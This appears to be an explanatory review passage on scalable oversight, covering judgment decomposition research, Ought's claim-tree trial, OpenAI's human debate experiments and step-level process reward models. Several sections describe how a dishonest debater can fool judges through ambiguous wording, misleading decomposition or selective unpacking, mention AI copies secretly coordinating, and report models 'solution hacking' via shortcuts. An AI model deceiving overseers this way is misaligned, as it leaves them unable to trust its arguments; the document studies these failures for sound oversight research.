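Decomposition mainly prevented enormous errors but did not make precise answers more common. In the 1994 experiment, 9.0% of the decomposed estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of the direct ones. People in both groups expected about a third or more of their answers to be that close.

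Decomposition helped most when people had no feeling for the whole question but knew something about its parts, and judges in a debate are often in that position. Developers could check this by comparing how much judges disagree about a claim with how much they disagree about its subclaims, much as MacGregor and Armstrong recommend for estimates. If judges disagree as much about the subclaims, splitting the claim is unlikely to help. But the check would miss errors that judges share. The researchers in these experiments also chose components they thought people could estimate, whereas a dishonest debater would look for ones that people get wrong.

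### Scoring traits before forming an impression

In 1956 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli Army, noticed that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits poorly predicted how well the recruits would do. He had the interviewers score six traits separately instead, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive rating after an ordinary interview. Combining that average with an intuitive rating made after the six scores gave the best predictions.

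Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, conclude from this that people should delay their overall judgment but not give it up. They think ordinary interviews fail partly because interviewers form too coherent a picture of the candidate. An interviewer who decides early on that someone is an extrovert will ask questions that confirm it. Similarly, the ratings of the students who read about the Quest lawsuit moved to fit their verdict. Interviewers who score each trait before they reach a verdict are less likely to fit the scores to it. But one interviewer still hears all the answers, so a good impression on one trait can raise the score on the next.

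Much larger studies also favor structured interviews, in which interviewers rate set traits in a standard way. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) combined 245 correlations between interview ratings and later outcomes, based on 86,311 people. How well interviews predicted those outcomes depended on both their structure and what interviewers asked about. Structured interviews usually have more relevant questions and clearer scales as well as separate scores, so their success doesn't show how much the separate scores contribute.

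The size of the benefit is also less certain than it once seemed. Companies only know how well people perform if they hired them, so researchers adjust the correlations between hiring assessments and job performance upward to estimate what they would find among all applicants. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier reanalysis that found flaws in these adjustments and lowered the average correlations for most of the leading hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20. Structured interviews still predicted job performance best.

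Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony adapted the structured interview into the mediating assessments protocol. If a company is thinking of buying a competitor, for example, its staff first list a few key issues, such as cost savings and hidden liabilities. They rate how strongly the evidence on each issue favors the deal, using only the facts about that issue. The board then discusses the ratings one by one. Board members don't discuss the deal as a whole until they see all the ratings together, unless someone discovers a fact that rules out the deal, such as accounting fraud.

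The protocol has no formula for combining the ratings. Kahneman and his coauthors advise against fixed weights, partly because one issue can affect how much another matters. A debate judge who followed a similar procedure could rate each subclaim separately and then notice that three of them repeat the same evidence, as in the book review example. The judge could also ignore the ratings and choose the side with the better story. There was little direct evidence for the protocol in 2019. A venture capital firm that used it reported saving time and making a few better decisions, but Kahneman and his coauthors expected measuring the effect to take years.

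### Agreement is not accuracy

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, once refused to replace overall ratings of grant proposals with separate ratings for each criterion, because nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) compared them at scientific conventions. Some participants gave each talk one overall rating, while others rated it on five criteria. Those who used the five criteria agreed with each other more in four of the six sessions, and three of these differences were statistically significant. In a second study, of posters, the separate ratings again produced more agreement, but the difference could have been due to chance.

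There was no correct rating for a talk, so these studies can't show whether the five criteria made people more accurate. If the five ratings are averaged, agreement should rise somewhat, because a careless rating on one criterion then has less effect. Agreement also depends on what people are rating. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined this after a mock review of top-quality proposals had found no agreement between reviewers. When all the proposals are excellent, reviewers have few real differences to agree about.

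*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports three later studies in which people rated colleges or job applicants. The researchers compared each person's ratings with the choices the same person made between pairs of colleges. Separate ratings combined by a formula matched these choices better than overall ratings did when there were ten colleges, but not when there were 60. Education researchers also disagree about whether separate or overall grades are more reliable, and Sievers (2023) notes in *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?* that this is still unsettled.

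Participants in all three 2010 studies preferred to give overall ratings. One explanation Arkes and colleagues considered is that an overall rating makes it easier to give weight to something appealing that should be ignored. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant facts about a job applicant. That would be useful in oversight, where an AI system's answer may be fluent and confident but wrong. NIH has since adopted a compromise, in which reviewers score five criteria and then give an overall score, weighing the criteria as they see fit.

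### Missing branches

A person who judges an argument part by part also has to notice which parts are missing. To work out how a system could fail, engineers use diagrams called fault trees, which have a branch for each kind of cause. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches.

They asked students to imagine 100 cases in which a car won't start and to divide them among the possible causes. One group saw the full tree, which had six branches and a seventh category, "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and a third saw one without the branches for the battery, the fuel system and the engine. They warned all three groups that the branches shown probably didn't cover everything.

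The students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and 39.0% under the starting system, ignition and mischief. In the group whose tree lacked those three branches, "other" should therefore have risen to 46.8%, but Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that it rose only to 14.0%. These students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see, including the battery, which rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In the third group, "other" should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%.

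Experience did not help much. Mechanics with an average of about 15 years in the job gave 21.5% to "other" when their colleagues' answers implied 44.1%. The groups had only 16 and 13 mechanics, so these figures are rough, but the gap is similar to the students'. In another experiment, people who saw an incomplete tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

Each of these people judged all the branches together, so isolation didn't cause the problem. Someone who reads a whole argument can overlook an omission just as easily. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out what is missing, while in consultancy nobody does. But a judge who sees only one branch of a claim tree can't notice that another is missing. If an AI system argues that a plan is safe because three possible failures are all unlikely, three isolated judges may each correctly agree that the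 failure they checked is unlikely, even though the plan has a fourth weakness that nobody mentioned.

Fischhoff and his coauthors also found that people thought a branch was more important when the tree showed it as two branches. Adding more detail to the tree had only a small effect. Someone designing a tree can therefore make a cause seem less likely by leaving it out, or more likely by dividing it in two.

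### Unpacking a possibility

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found a similar effect among doctors. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Those three diagnoses fall under "none of the above" on the short list, so both groups should have given the same total to everything except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy. That total was 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

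Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. In their theory, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)], where s(A) is the support a person finds for A as described. Replacing a description with a list of more specific possibilities, called "unpacking" it, usually increases its support. Suppose the two named diagnoses have a combined support of 1 and "none of the above" also has a support of 1, which gives the 50% from the short list. If naming three more diseases raises the support for everything other than the original two diagnoses to 2.2, the probability of that group becomes 2.2/3.2, or 69%. The list may remind doctors of diseases they had forgotten, or lead them to take more seriously the ones they had already considered.

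Redelmeier's team divided a heart attack patient's future into four periods. They gave 52 physicians in Tel Aviv the same description of the patient, a 67-year-old man, and asked each for the probability of only one outcome. Forgetting can't explain the results.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in the hospital | 14% |
| Leaves the hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
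| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the total should be 100%. All four averages were higher than the rates in published studies. A supervisor who accepted every claim that judges thought more than 50% likely would accept both that the man will die within ten years and that he won't. Dividing each figure by 1.64 would make the total 100% and reduce the estimated chance of living more than ten years to 42%. But the supervisor can do this only if they have all four figures and know the list is complete.

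The physicians weren't simply inclined to believe whatever they were asked about. When Redelmeier's team asked medical students about the same patient, half put his chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and the other half put his chance of dying there at 21%, for a total of 99%. Asking judges whether a claim is true or false may therefore be safer than asking about one of several alternatives, although Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found in 1999 that even two opposite probabilities don't always add up to 100%.

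Unpacking can affect what people do as well as what they believe. Redelmeier's team described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students, and told all of them that many diagnoses were possible. When the only example given was sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When the examples also included several more serious conditions, 32% did. Unpacking also affects experts in other fields. *Auditor Probability Judgments* reports that experienced accountants judged a possibility more than twice as likely when they considered it as four separate ones.

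Unpacking an event into examples doesn't always make it seem more likely. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai describe earlier research in which people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". Unusual or weak examples may replace the stronger ones people would have thought of themselves. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis and colleagues also found that varied examples made an event seem more likely than similar ones did. People thought an Italian businessman was more likely to visit a European city when the examples were Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki than when they were Warsaw, Budapest and Prague.

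A dishonest debater could use this without making a false statement. They could make a failure seem likely by dividing it into several varied, plausible scenarios, or unlikely by mentioning a few odd ones and adding "or any other cause". Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing equally specific possibilities and unpacking the alternatives to whatever someone is focusing on. An honest opponent could do this for a judge who reads the whole debate, but a judge who sees only one possibility has nothing to compare it with.

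The heart attack questions most resemble claim trees, because different people judged different parts. But every physician read the full description of the patient, whereas a judge in a claim tree may see only a few lines of the evidence.

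## Trials in which judges saw only part of an argument

Ought's trial of claim trees, published in January 2020, is the most direct test of whether isolated verdicts can be combined into a sound judgment of the whole argument. The judges did better than chance, but how much better depended on how the researchers combined the verdicts. Around the same time, researchers at OpenAI ran physics debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could win by changing what a small claim meant.

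### Judging film reviews from a few quotations

In Ought's trial, an expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true, and then built a claim tree to support the claim even if it was false. A second expert read the review and added rebuttals, which had to be quotations from it.

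Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttals. At depth 2, the tree had subclaims with their own quotations and averaged 4.2 steps. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and estimated how likely it was given the quotations. No judge read the review, which could be 5,000 characters long.

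At least four people judged each step. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim gave a median estimate of 50% for true and false claims alike, so they had no useful prior beliefs about the reviews.

The researchers passed a step if a percentile of the judges' estimates was above a threshold. They then applied the weakest-link rule, rejecting the main claim if any step failed. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

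| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 (claim only) | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| Depth 1 (claim and quotations) | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Depth 2 (separate steps) | 69% | 91% | 42% |

At depth 2, the procedure accepted only 11 claims, 10 of which were true, and rejected 14 true claims. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it looked for settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%.

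The researchers chose these settings separately for each depth after seeing the data, which inflates the results. The same fitting produced 55% accuracy at depth 0, where the judges knew nothing, and rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. With so few trees, the 69% also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even before allowing for the fitting. The trial didn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1.

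### When one skeptic can reject an argument

The best setting for depth 2 used the 1st percentile of the estimates and a threshold of 23%. Each step had seven or eight estimates on average, so the 1st percentile was practically the lowest of them. A tree had about 32 estimates in all, and any one judge could usually cause the main claim to be rejected by giving an estimate well below 23%.

Less extreme settings did worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy was 59%, precision was 60% and recall was 50%. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 55%.

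A veto probably helped because the judges were too trusting. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including many where the expert thought the claim was false. Averaging over more judges would not have removed this error, because it was systematic. Sometimes a few judges noticed a problem that the others missed, and the veto made use of that. But judges disagreed so much about the same step that the veto also blocked most of the true claims.

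A veto also rejects more true claims as trees grow. If 42% of true claims pass with 4.2 steps, and each step passes or fails independently, each step passes about 81% of the time. Adding another layer, with three subclaims under each subclaim, would make about 13 steps, and only about 7% of true claims would pass. Ought hoped accuracy would rise with depth. That could happen if smaller steps were easier to judge, but the difference between depths 1 and 2 was too small to show whether it did.

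### Missing evidence and misleading quotations

Ought examined the errors under the 25th-percentile setting and listed nine false claims that judges had accepted, although its accuracy figures imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. Eight also had steps that were still too complex, although the tree was meant to simplify them.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was spreading around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic take on history. The judges didn't notice that none of the subclaims supported the part about the political statement.

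The second expert couldn't point out what the argument lacked, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review and no quotation could show it. A debater could have explained the gap in one sentence. The error therefore suggests a flaw in the trial's rules more than in judging arguments in steps, and Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words.

Quotations that mislead out of context are harder to deal with. In the example of the film about high-school activists, the quotations about "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support the claim, although the full review mentions that one activist is a college graduate. Ought described the general pattern with two probabilities, where S is a false claim, q is a quotation and t is the full text:

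P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The claim is more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. Sometimes a quotation of 300 characters instead of 200 would have corrected the impression. In other cases, the evidence was scattered across the review.

For a judge who sees only the quotation, 60% is a sensible estimate of the chance that the claim is true. More careful judges would reach the same answer, so neither training nor a larger jury would help. Someone has to notice that the quotation is misleading and find a short way to show it.

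Other kinds of missing context are easier to spot. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 longer answers. Only one misstated the original answer, but another 13 were correct but couldn't be understood on their own. Those 13 made up 3.2% of the claims, an average of almost one per answer. A judge who reads that "she" won a prize can see that a name is missing. The quotations about the activists would pass a check for missing context of this kind, because they make sense on their own.

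Missing context also led judges to reject true claims. Of the 12 true claims that failed, six had evidence too indirect for a small tree. For example, a reviewer might show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 failures, so more careful preparation might have prevented some of them.

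### Did isolation cause the errors?

The trial can't show whether isolation made the judges less accurate, because no group of judges saw a whole depth-2 tree or a whole review. The experts who read the reviews supplied the correct answers, so there is no separate measure of how accurate a reader of the review would have been. Isolation would appear to have lowered accuracy if people reading the whole tree had been right 80% of the time, and to have raised it if they had been right 60% of the time.

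The closest comparison is with depth 1, where each judge saw a complete but very short argument. Judges who saw separate steps did about as well, so there is no sign that splitting the argument hurt. But depth-2 trees contained more evidence than depth-1 trees, which may have hidden any harm.

The examples suggest that seeing only part of an argument was not the main problem. Judges of the claim about China saw all four subclaims together and still missed the gap. A judge who saw the whole tree about the activists would have learned nothing more about their ages, because the tree did not contain that evidence. In the second case, the experts caused the damage by reducing a review to a few lines, and those lines would also mislead a judge who saw the whole tree.

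The choice of material also limits what the trial can show. Ought's staff wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited depth-2 trees. The claims needed only small inferences from the text, unlike most of the questions that make oversight difficult. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, although the researchers excluded judgments from those who said this had given them context.

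### Physics debates between people

Unlike the film experts, debaters can answer each other and explain what a quotation leaves out. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they organized at OpenAI in late 2019. One person defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one. In one puzzle, the question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on each debate.

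The first debates were free-form, with statements of up to 350 characters. They didn't work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions. For example, when an honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, the opponent asked what that meant and then asked a new question.

Dishonest debaters could also win by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and making claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. The honest side seemed to do worse when it spent the debate attacking this argument instead of presenting its own. The dishonest side's advantage resembles the one a lawyer gets by giving jurors a story early.

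Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules:

- In each round, both debaters write their arguments at the same time, using two to four claims and no more than 250 characters.
- Each debater then objects to parts of the other's argument. If a debater contests an objection, it can become the subject of the next round.
- The judge decides the debate on the last round alone, but may read earlier rounds to understand what the claims mean.
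- The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest. Anyone the judge catches lying therefore loses, and the judge can accept anything that both debaters agree on.

The last rule spares the judge from weighing two large arguments, because finding evidence of a lie is often easier. The assumption may be false, particularly early in training, when both AI systems might mislead the judge. The researchers argued that honesty would still be the best strategy if an honest side usually beat a dishonest one. They acknowledged that a judge who rewards only perfect honesty might give an AI system no reason to become slightly more honest.

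### How one phrase can have two meanings

The stricter rules exposed a problem with language. Suppose an iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a full tub. A dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge.

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't mean the water will spill. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, the water would spill if its displacement increased, but its displacement doesn't increase. When the honest debater attacks one step, the opponent adopts whichever meaning makes that step true.

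Two isolated judges could each reasonably accept the step they saw, using the meaning that made sense of it, and the combined argument would still be wrong. An honest debater can explain the trick, but in the trials they often couldn't explain it in 250 characters clearly enough for someone who didn't know the physics. The judge can't simply penalize vague language, because honest debaters also have to use it when space is short.

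Cross-examination was the researchers' solution. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a claim. That copy doesn't know which step will come under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that will be convenient later:

- If the copy replies that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling.
- If the copy replies that it means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases.
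- If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers that a debater chooses to present. In theory, this can make debate much more powerful. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends the problems debate can settle from the class PSPACE to NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long. The debaters can commit to details of an argument far too long for the judge to read.

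Because people, unlike AI systems, cannot be copied, the human debaters told each other in advance how they would answer. If an answer came as a surprise, they went back to an earlier point and continued from there. This required them to cooperate in good faith, so the trials did not fully test how an evasive opponent would behave. Barnes and colleagues also worried that AI systems might learn to answer unpredictably while secretly coordinating with their own copies.

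Cross-examination doesn't help when every claim is clear and true but the overall impression is wrong. In those cases, Barnes and Christiano relied on the holistic question they had added to each round. They also stopped asking whether each claim was true and instead had debaters propose competing answers to smaller questions. France has no king, so a judge may not know whether to call "The King of France is bald" true or false, but can still recognize that one answer about France is more helpful than another.

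These changes gave the judge more context while keeping the final dispute small. It is hard to say how much they helped, because the team abandoned statistical comparisons early and concentrated on finding and fixing failures. Team members also often served as the debaters. The trials therefore show several ways for a dishonest debater to win, but not how often each would work against a typical judge.

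### Solving problems in ten-minute turns

In these trials, people who understood the whole question divided up the argument. Factored cognition is more ambitious, because workers who lack context also have to decide how to divide the problem. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes a late-2018 experiment in which 103 programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new.

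The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. One puzzle went through 41 players without anyone fixing a mistake in a single line of code. In another, the players' answer was wrong by only 0.00000001.

One participant recalled ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear task that didn't require understanding the full puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But someone looking for a mistake often had to understand both the puzzle and the code.

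Goldhaber and Evans thought the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but they hadn't compared the two rigorously. Players might also have improved with practice. Goldhaber later said they couldn't conclude much, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the poor results. The players worked one after another and could read all the earlier notes, whereas the workers in a claim tree have separate tasks.

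### Would much larger trees work?

The researcher John Wentworth draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that people are generally bad at dividing up intellectual problems, and cites a relay participant who said that progress rarely accumulated until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Wentworth presents this as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, but he also gives examples from business. In one, he would expect a business owner who knew the law to write a better contract than an owner who understands the deal working with a lawyer who knows how to write contracts.

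Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. But he objects that an oversight method based on factored cognition has to divide every important part of a problem, so a single part that people can't divide may make the method fail. He also expects bad ideas to spread through a large tree. If a worker near the bottom sends back a false but urgent message, others may pass it upward because it is persuasive.

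Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the relay was a poor guide to what AI systems could do. Before anyone had played, he predicted that a puzzle that would take one person about five hours might take a relay more than 250 hours, so the relay's failure didn't surprise him. Copies of one AI system could all use an elaborate way of working together after learning it once, while an organization has to train every employee. The copies could also form a far larger tree. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 layers would approximate an organization with about 2¹⁰⁰ members.

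Wentworth agreed that the copies might coordinate better and said researchers should test this with people. He found the size of the tree a less convincing argument, because human organizations seem to get worse at coordinating as they grow. Another researcher, Wei Dai, suggested that this is largely because employees have conflicting interests, which copies of one AI system might not have. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared goals.

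Shah is right that a few dozen people with ten minutes each are a weak test of a huge tree of AI systems, but size alone would not fix the errors in the claim trees. If the quotations about the activists leave out their ages, more judges won't find them unless some can go back to the review. A larger tree helps only if someone realizes that evidence may be missing and has workers look for it.

### What makes something a subproblem?

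In a series of posts on factored cognition, Rafael Harth tried to explain why some problems are easier to divide than others. He proposed that a good subproblem has a short answer, counting only the part that matters to the larger problem. A chess player considering a bishop move may need to know only that the move is terrible, however long it took to find out. If the player instead asks someone to think about the game for an hour, the result may be dozens of half-formed insights that nobody can summarize.

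This also explains the errors in the trials. Writing a fast test for prime numbers is a good subproblem because the next programmer can use the test without knowing how it works. But whether a film review is favorable may depend on the tone of a whole paragraph, which no short answer may be able to convey. In that case, judges can lose information they need even if each of them does their job well.

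Harth also thought it would be difficult to choose the questions. Someone working on a hard problem asks a question, learns from the answer and then asks a better one. A worker with an hour can do this only a few times. Asking another worker for the best next question doesn't help much, because finding it may require most of the understanding needed to solve the problem. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would not get people who were new to a subject, with at most 30 minutes each, to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook this way.

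In response, a reader pointed out that such a failure would be weak evidence about much larger systems. Ought had chosen tasks on which success would support the case for safety but failure would not rule out factored cognition. The reader didn't expect a small group to succeed without extra help, such as software that divides questions automatically or reuses successful strategies. This defense is fair, but it means affordable experiments with people can more easily provide evidence for factored cognition than against it.

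The difficulty of choosing questions matters less for debate, because the debaters divide up the problem and the judge only has to check part of the result. Harth, for example, divided a university-level algebra proof into seven claims. One was that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which a judge can check with high-school mathematics without knowing what the proof is about. For this reason, he was much more optimistic about debate than about factored cognition, although the problem of obfuscated arguments discouraged him.

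The relay experiment is therefore weak evidence against recursive debate, whose judges don't have to find a solution. The claim trees are more relevant, because judges accepted false claims even though the trees were prepared by experts who had read the whole review.

### No larger trial

No one appears to have published a larger version of the claim-tree trial. Ought's project page lists several programs for dividing up questions, including Mosaic and Patchwork, but building them didn't settle whether verdicts on the parts of an argument combine into a correct verdict on the whole. Evans announced the claim-tree results in a forum post, and its only comment is from a reader asking what happened to the research and what that implies for factored cognition.

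A more informative trial would show some judges isolated steps, others the whole tree and others the full review. Researchers would fix the rule for combining verdicts in advance. They would also need many more arguments, about 290 per group to reliably distinguish 70% accuracy from 80%, or fewer if every group judged the same ones.

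## Checking AI reasoning step by step

Three years after Ought's trial, OpenAI published about 800,000 human verdicts on individual steps in AI-written math solutions, collected for process supervision. The labelers had far more context than Ought's isolated judges. OpenAI used their verdicts to train a reward model that was good at picking correct solutions. In other work, though, some answers have been wrong or badly supported even when every step looked acceptable.

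### What the labelers saw

Lightman and colleagues gave labelers a problem, an AI model's step-by-step solution, and the correct final answer. They withheld worked solutions so that labelers would not favor one method, but included the answer because it sometimes helped labelers notice their own misunderstandings. Someone supervising a more capable AI system would often not have the answer, so the labelers had an easier task than the one process supervision is ultimately meant for.

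The instructions defined a neutral step as one that was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contained only calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step also made progress toward the solution. Any other step was negative, and the labeler stopped at the first negative one.

An early phase of the project showed why progress matters. Labelers judged several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Some solutions then got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but barely moved toward an answer. A rule that accepted any argument made of correct steps would have accepted these solutions.

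For most of the project, the team chose solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase reached the right answer, yet labelers marked 74% of the steps as correct. The labels contain mistakes. To join the project, a labeler had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

### From step scores to a score for the solution

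In the main test, a model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the reward model chose the best one. Its choice was right on 78.2% of problems when it multiplied the step scores and 77.6% when it used only the lowest step score. Treating neutral steps as bad changed these figures to 77.4% and 77.8%, respectively.

The rule for combining verdicts therefore hardly mattered, whereas it made a large difference in Ought's trial. One likely reason is that a solution to a mathematics problem is a chain of steps, which suits both rules. The reward model also had only to rank solutions, while Ought had to decide whether to accept each claim.

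Lightman and colleagues then ran a test with more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the team also ran a smaller comparison using identical ones, and training on steps again gave better results. In that comparison, the large reward model labeled the solutions in place of people.

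In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues had found less of a difference. On grade-school problems, feedback on final answers was enough to get the answers right, and step feedback mainly reduced errors in the reasoning. They recommended outcome feedback where there is a reliable and complete way to evaluate results, and step feedback elsewhere. But step feedback is easiest to test in subjects like mathematics, where researchers can check the results.

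One error that Lightman's reward model missed shows how much a step can depend on an earlier one. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The problem is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution correctly counts 5 × 6 = 30 ways to make the two moves. It then counts five ways to exchange the same color, one for each color, and concludes that the probability is 1/6.

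The right answer is 1/3. Bob has two balls of the color Alice gave him, and the total of 30 counts them separately, so there are ten ways for Alice and Bob to exchange balls of the same color. The line "Five colors, so five ways" would be fine if the solution had counted colors from the start, so someone who saw only that line would have no reason to object.

### What a step label means in 2026

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists two common ones. One is to ask another model to judge the steps. The other, used by a system called Math-Shepherd, is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step. The step gets a high score if these attempts tend to reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, it might score 0.75.

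Although each step gets its own score, the score measures whether the step tends to lead to the correct final answer, while OpenAI's labelers judged the step itself. A model may make an arithmetic slip, correct it two lines later and finish correctly, so a wrong step can score well. A correct step can score badly if it leads into a hard calculation. The method also works only when the final answer is known.

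*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct the errors in such labels. On a measure that combines precision and recall, its reward model scored up to 27 percentage points higher at telling correct steps from incorrect ones than models trained on the uncorrected labels. According to a survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic labels can still be worse than those from people or language models acting as judges, though filtering for consensus helps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores each step by changes in a model's own probabilities for right and wrong answers instead of by repeated sampling. This reduces the computation needed by more than 80%, but each step's score still depends on the final answer.

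Even human labelers can't always tell how to judge the steps that follow an error. If one line gives 12 instead of 14 and the next correctly doubles it to 24, it isn't clear whether to mark the second line correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the question by recording only the position of the first error. But the first error may not matter if the model later fixes it. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a mathematics student examined a 97-step solution in which the model seemed to detect its own errors and repeatedly tried to correct them.

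*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* points out that reward models also usually score steps without representing how one step depends on another. It describes an exception from 2025 that estimates where the first invalid step occurs and combines the probabilities using the chain rule, as Barnes and Christiano's debate rules did.

Step labels are harder to define for AI agents that take actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often not clear-cut whether a single action is correct, so researchers estimate this from what eventually happens. Opening the wrong menu, for example, may be a mistake or a sensible way to look around. For *OSReward* (2026), six graduate students went step by step through recordings of agents using computers, then gave a single verdict on each run as a whole and wrote down their reasons. Three of the students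 judged each run independently, and more experienced reviewers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours.

### Right answers reached by the wrong method

A solution may contain no false step and still not do what the reader wanted. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied "solution hacking", where a model reaches the right answer to a hard science problem by replacing the essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing. Their automated judges found it in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

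In one example, a model had to identify a salt of the metal thallium. It recalled thallium sulfate, calculated that thallium makes up 81% of its mass, and stopped when this matched the problem. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). In a similar problem, another solution first derived an equation that any answer had to satisfy, then tried iron and used the same equation to rule out the alternatives. Both solutions tested a candidate correctly, but only someone who looked at the whole of the first solution could see that it had not excluded the other salts.

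Ren and colleagues tested an ordinary step checker on 109 correct answers reached by a shortcut and 117 reached honestly. It found no error in 14.7% of the shortcuts and flagged 53.0% of the honest solutions for small slips. They report that only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were shortcuts, a measure known as precision, but their other figures imply about 60% (93 of 155). The lower figure would fit a collection in which three in ten solutions used shortcuts, but they do not say they adjusted for this. Flagging every solution in the test would have given a precision of 48%, so the checker was a poor detector on either figure.

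The test gives less support to the idea that shortcuts consist of flawless steps, since only about 16 of the 109 shortcuts passed the checker. The checker's larger problem was that it also rejected many honest solutions.

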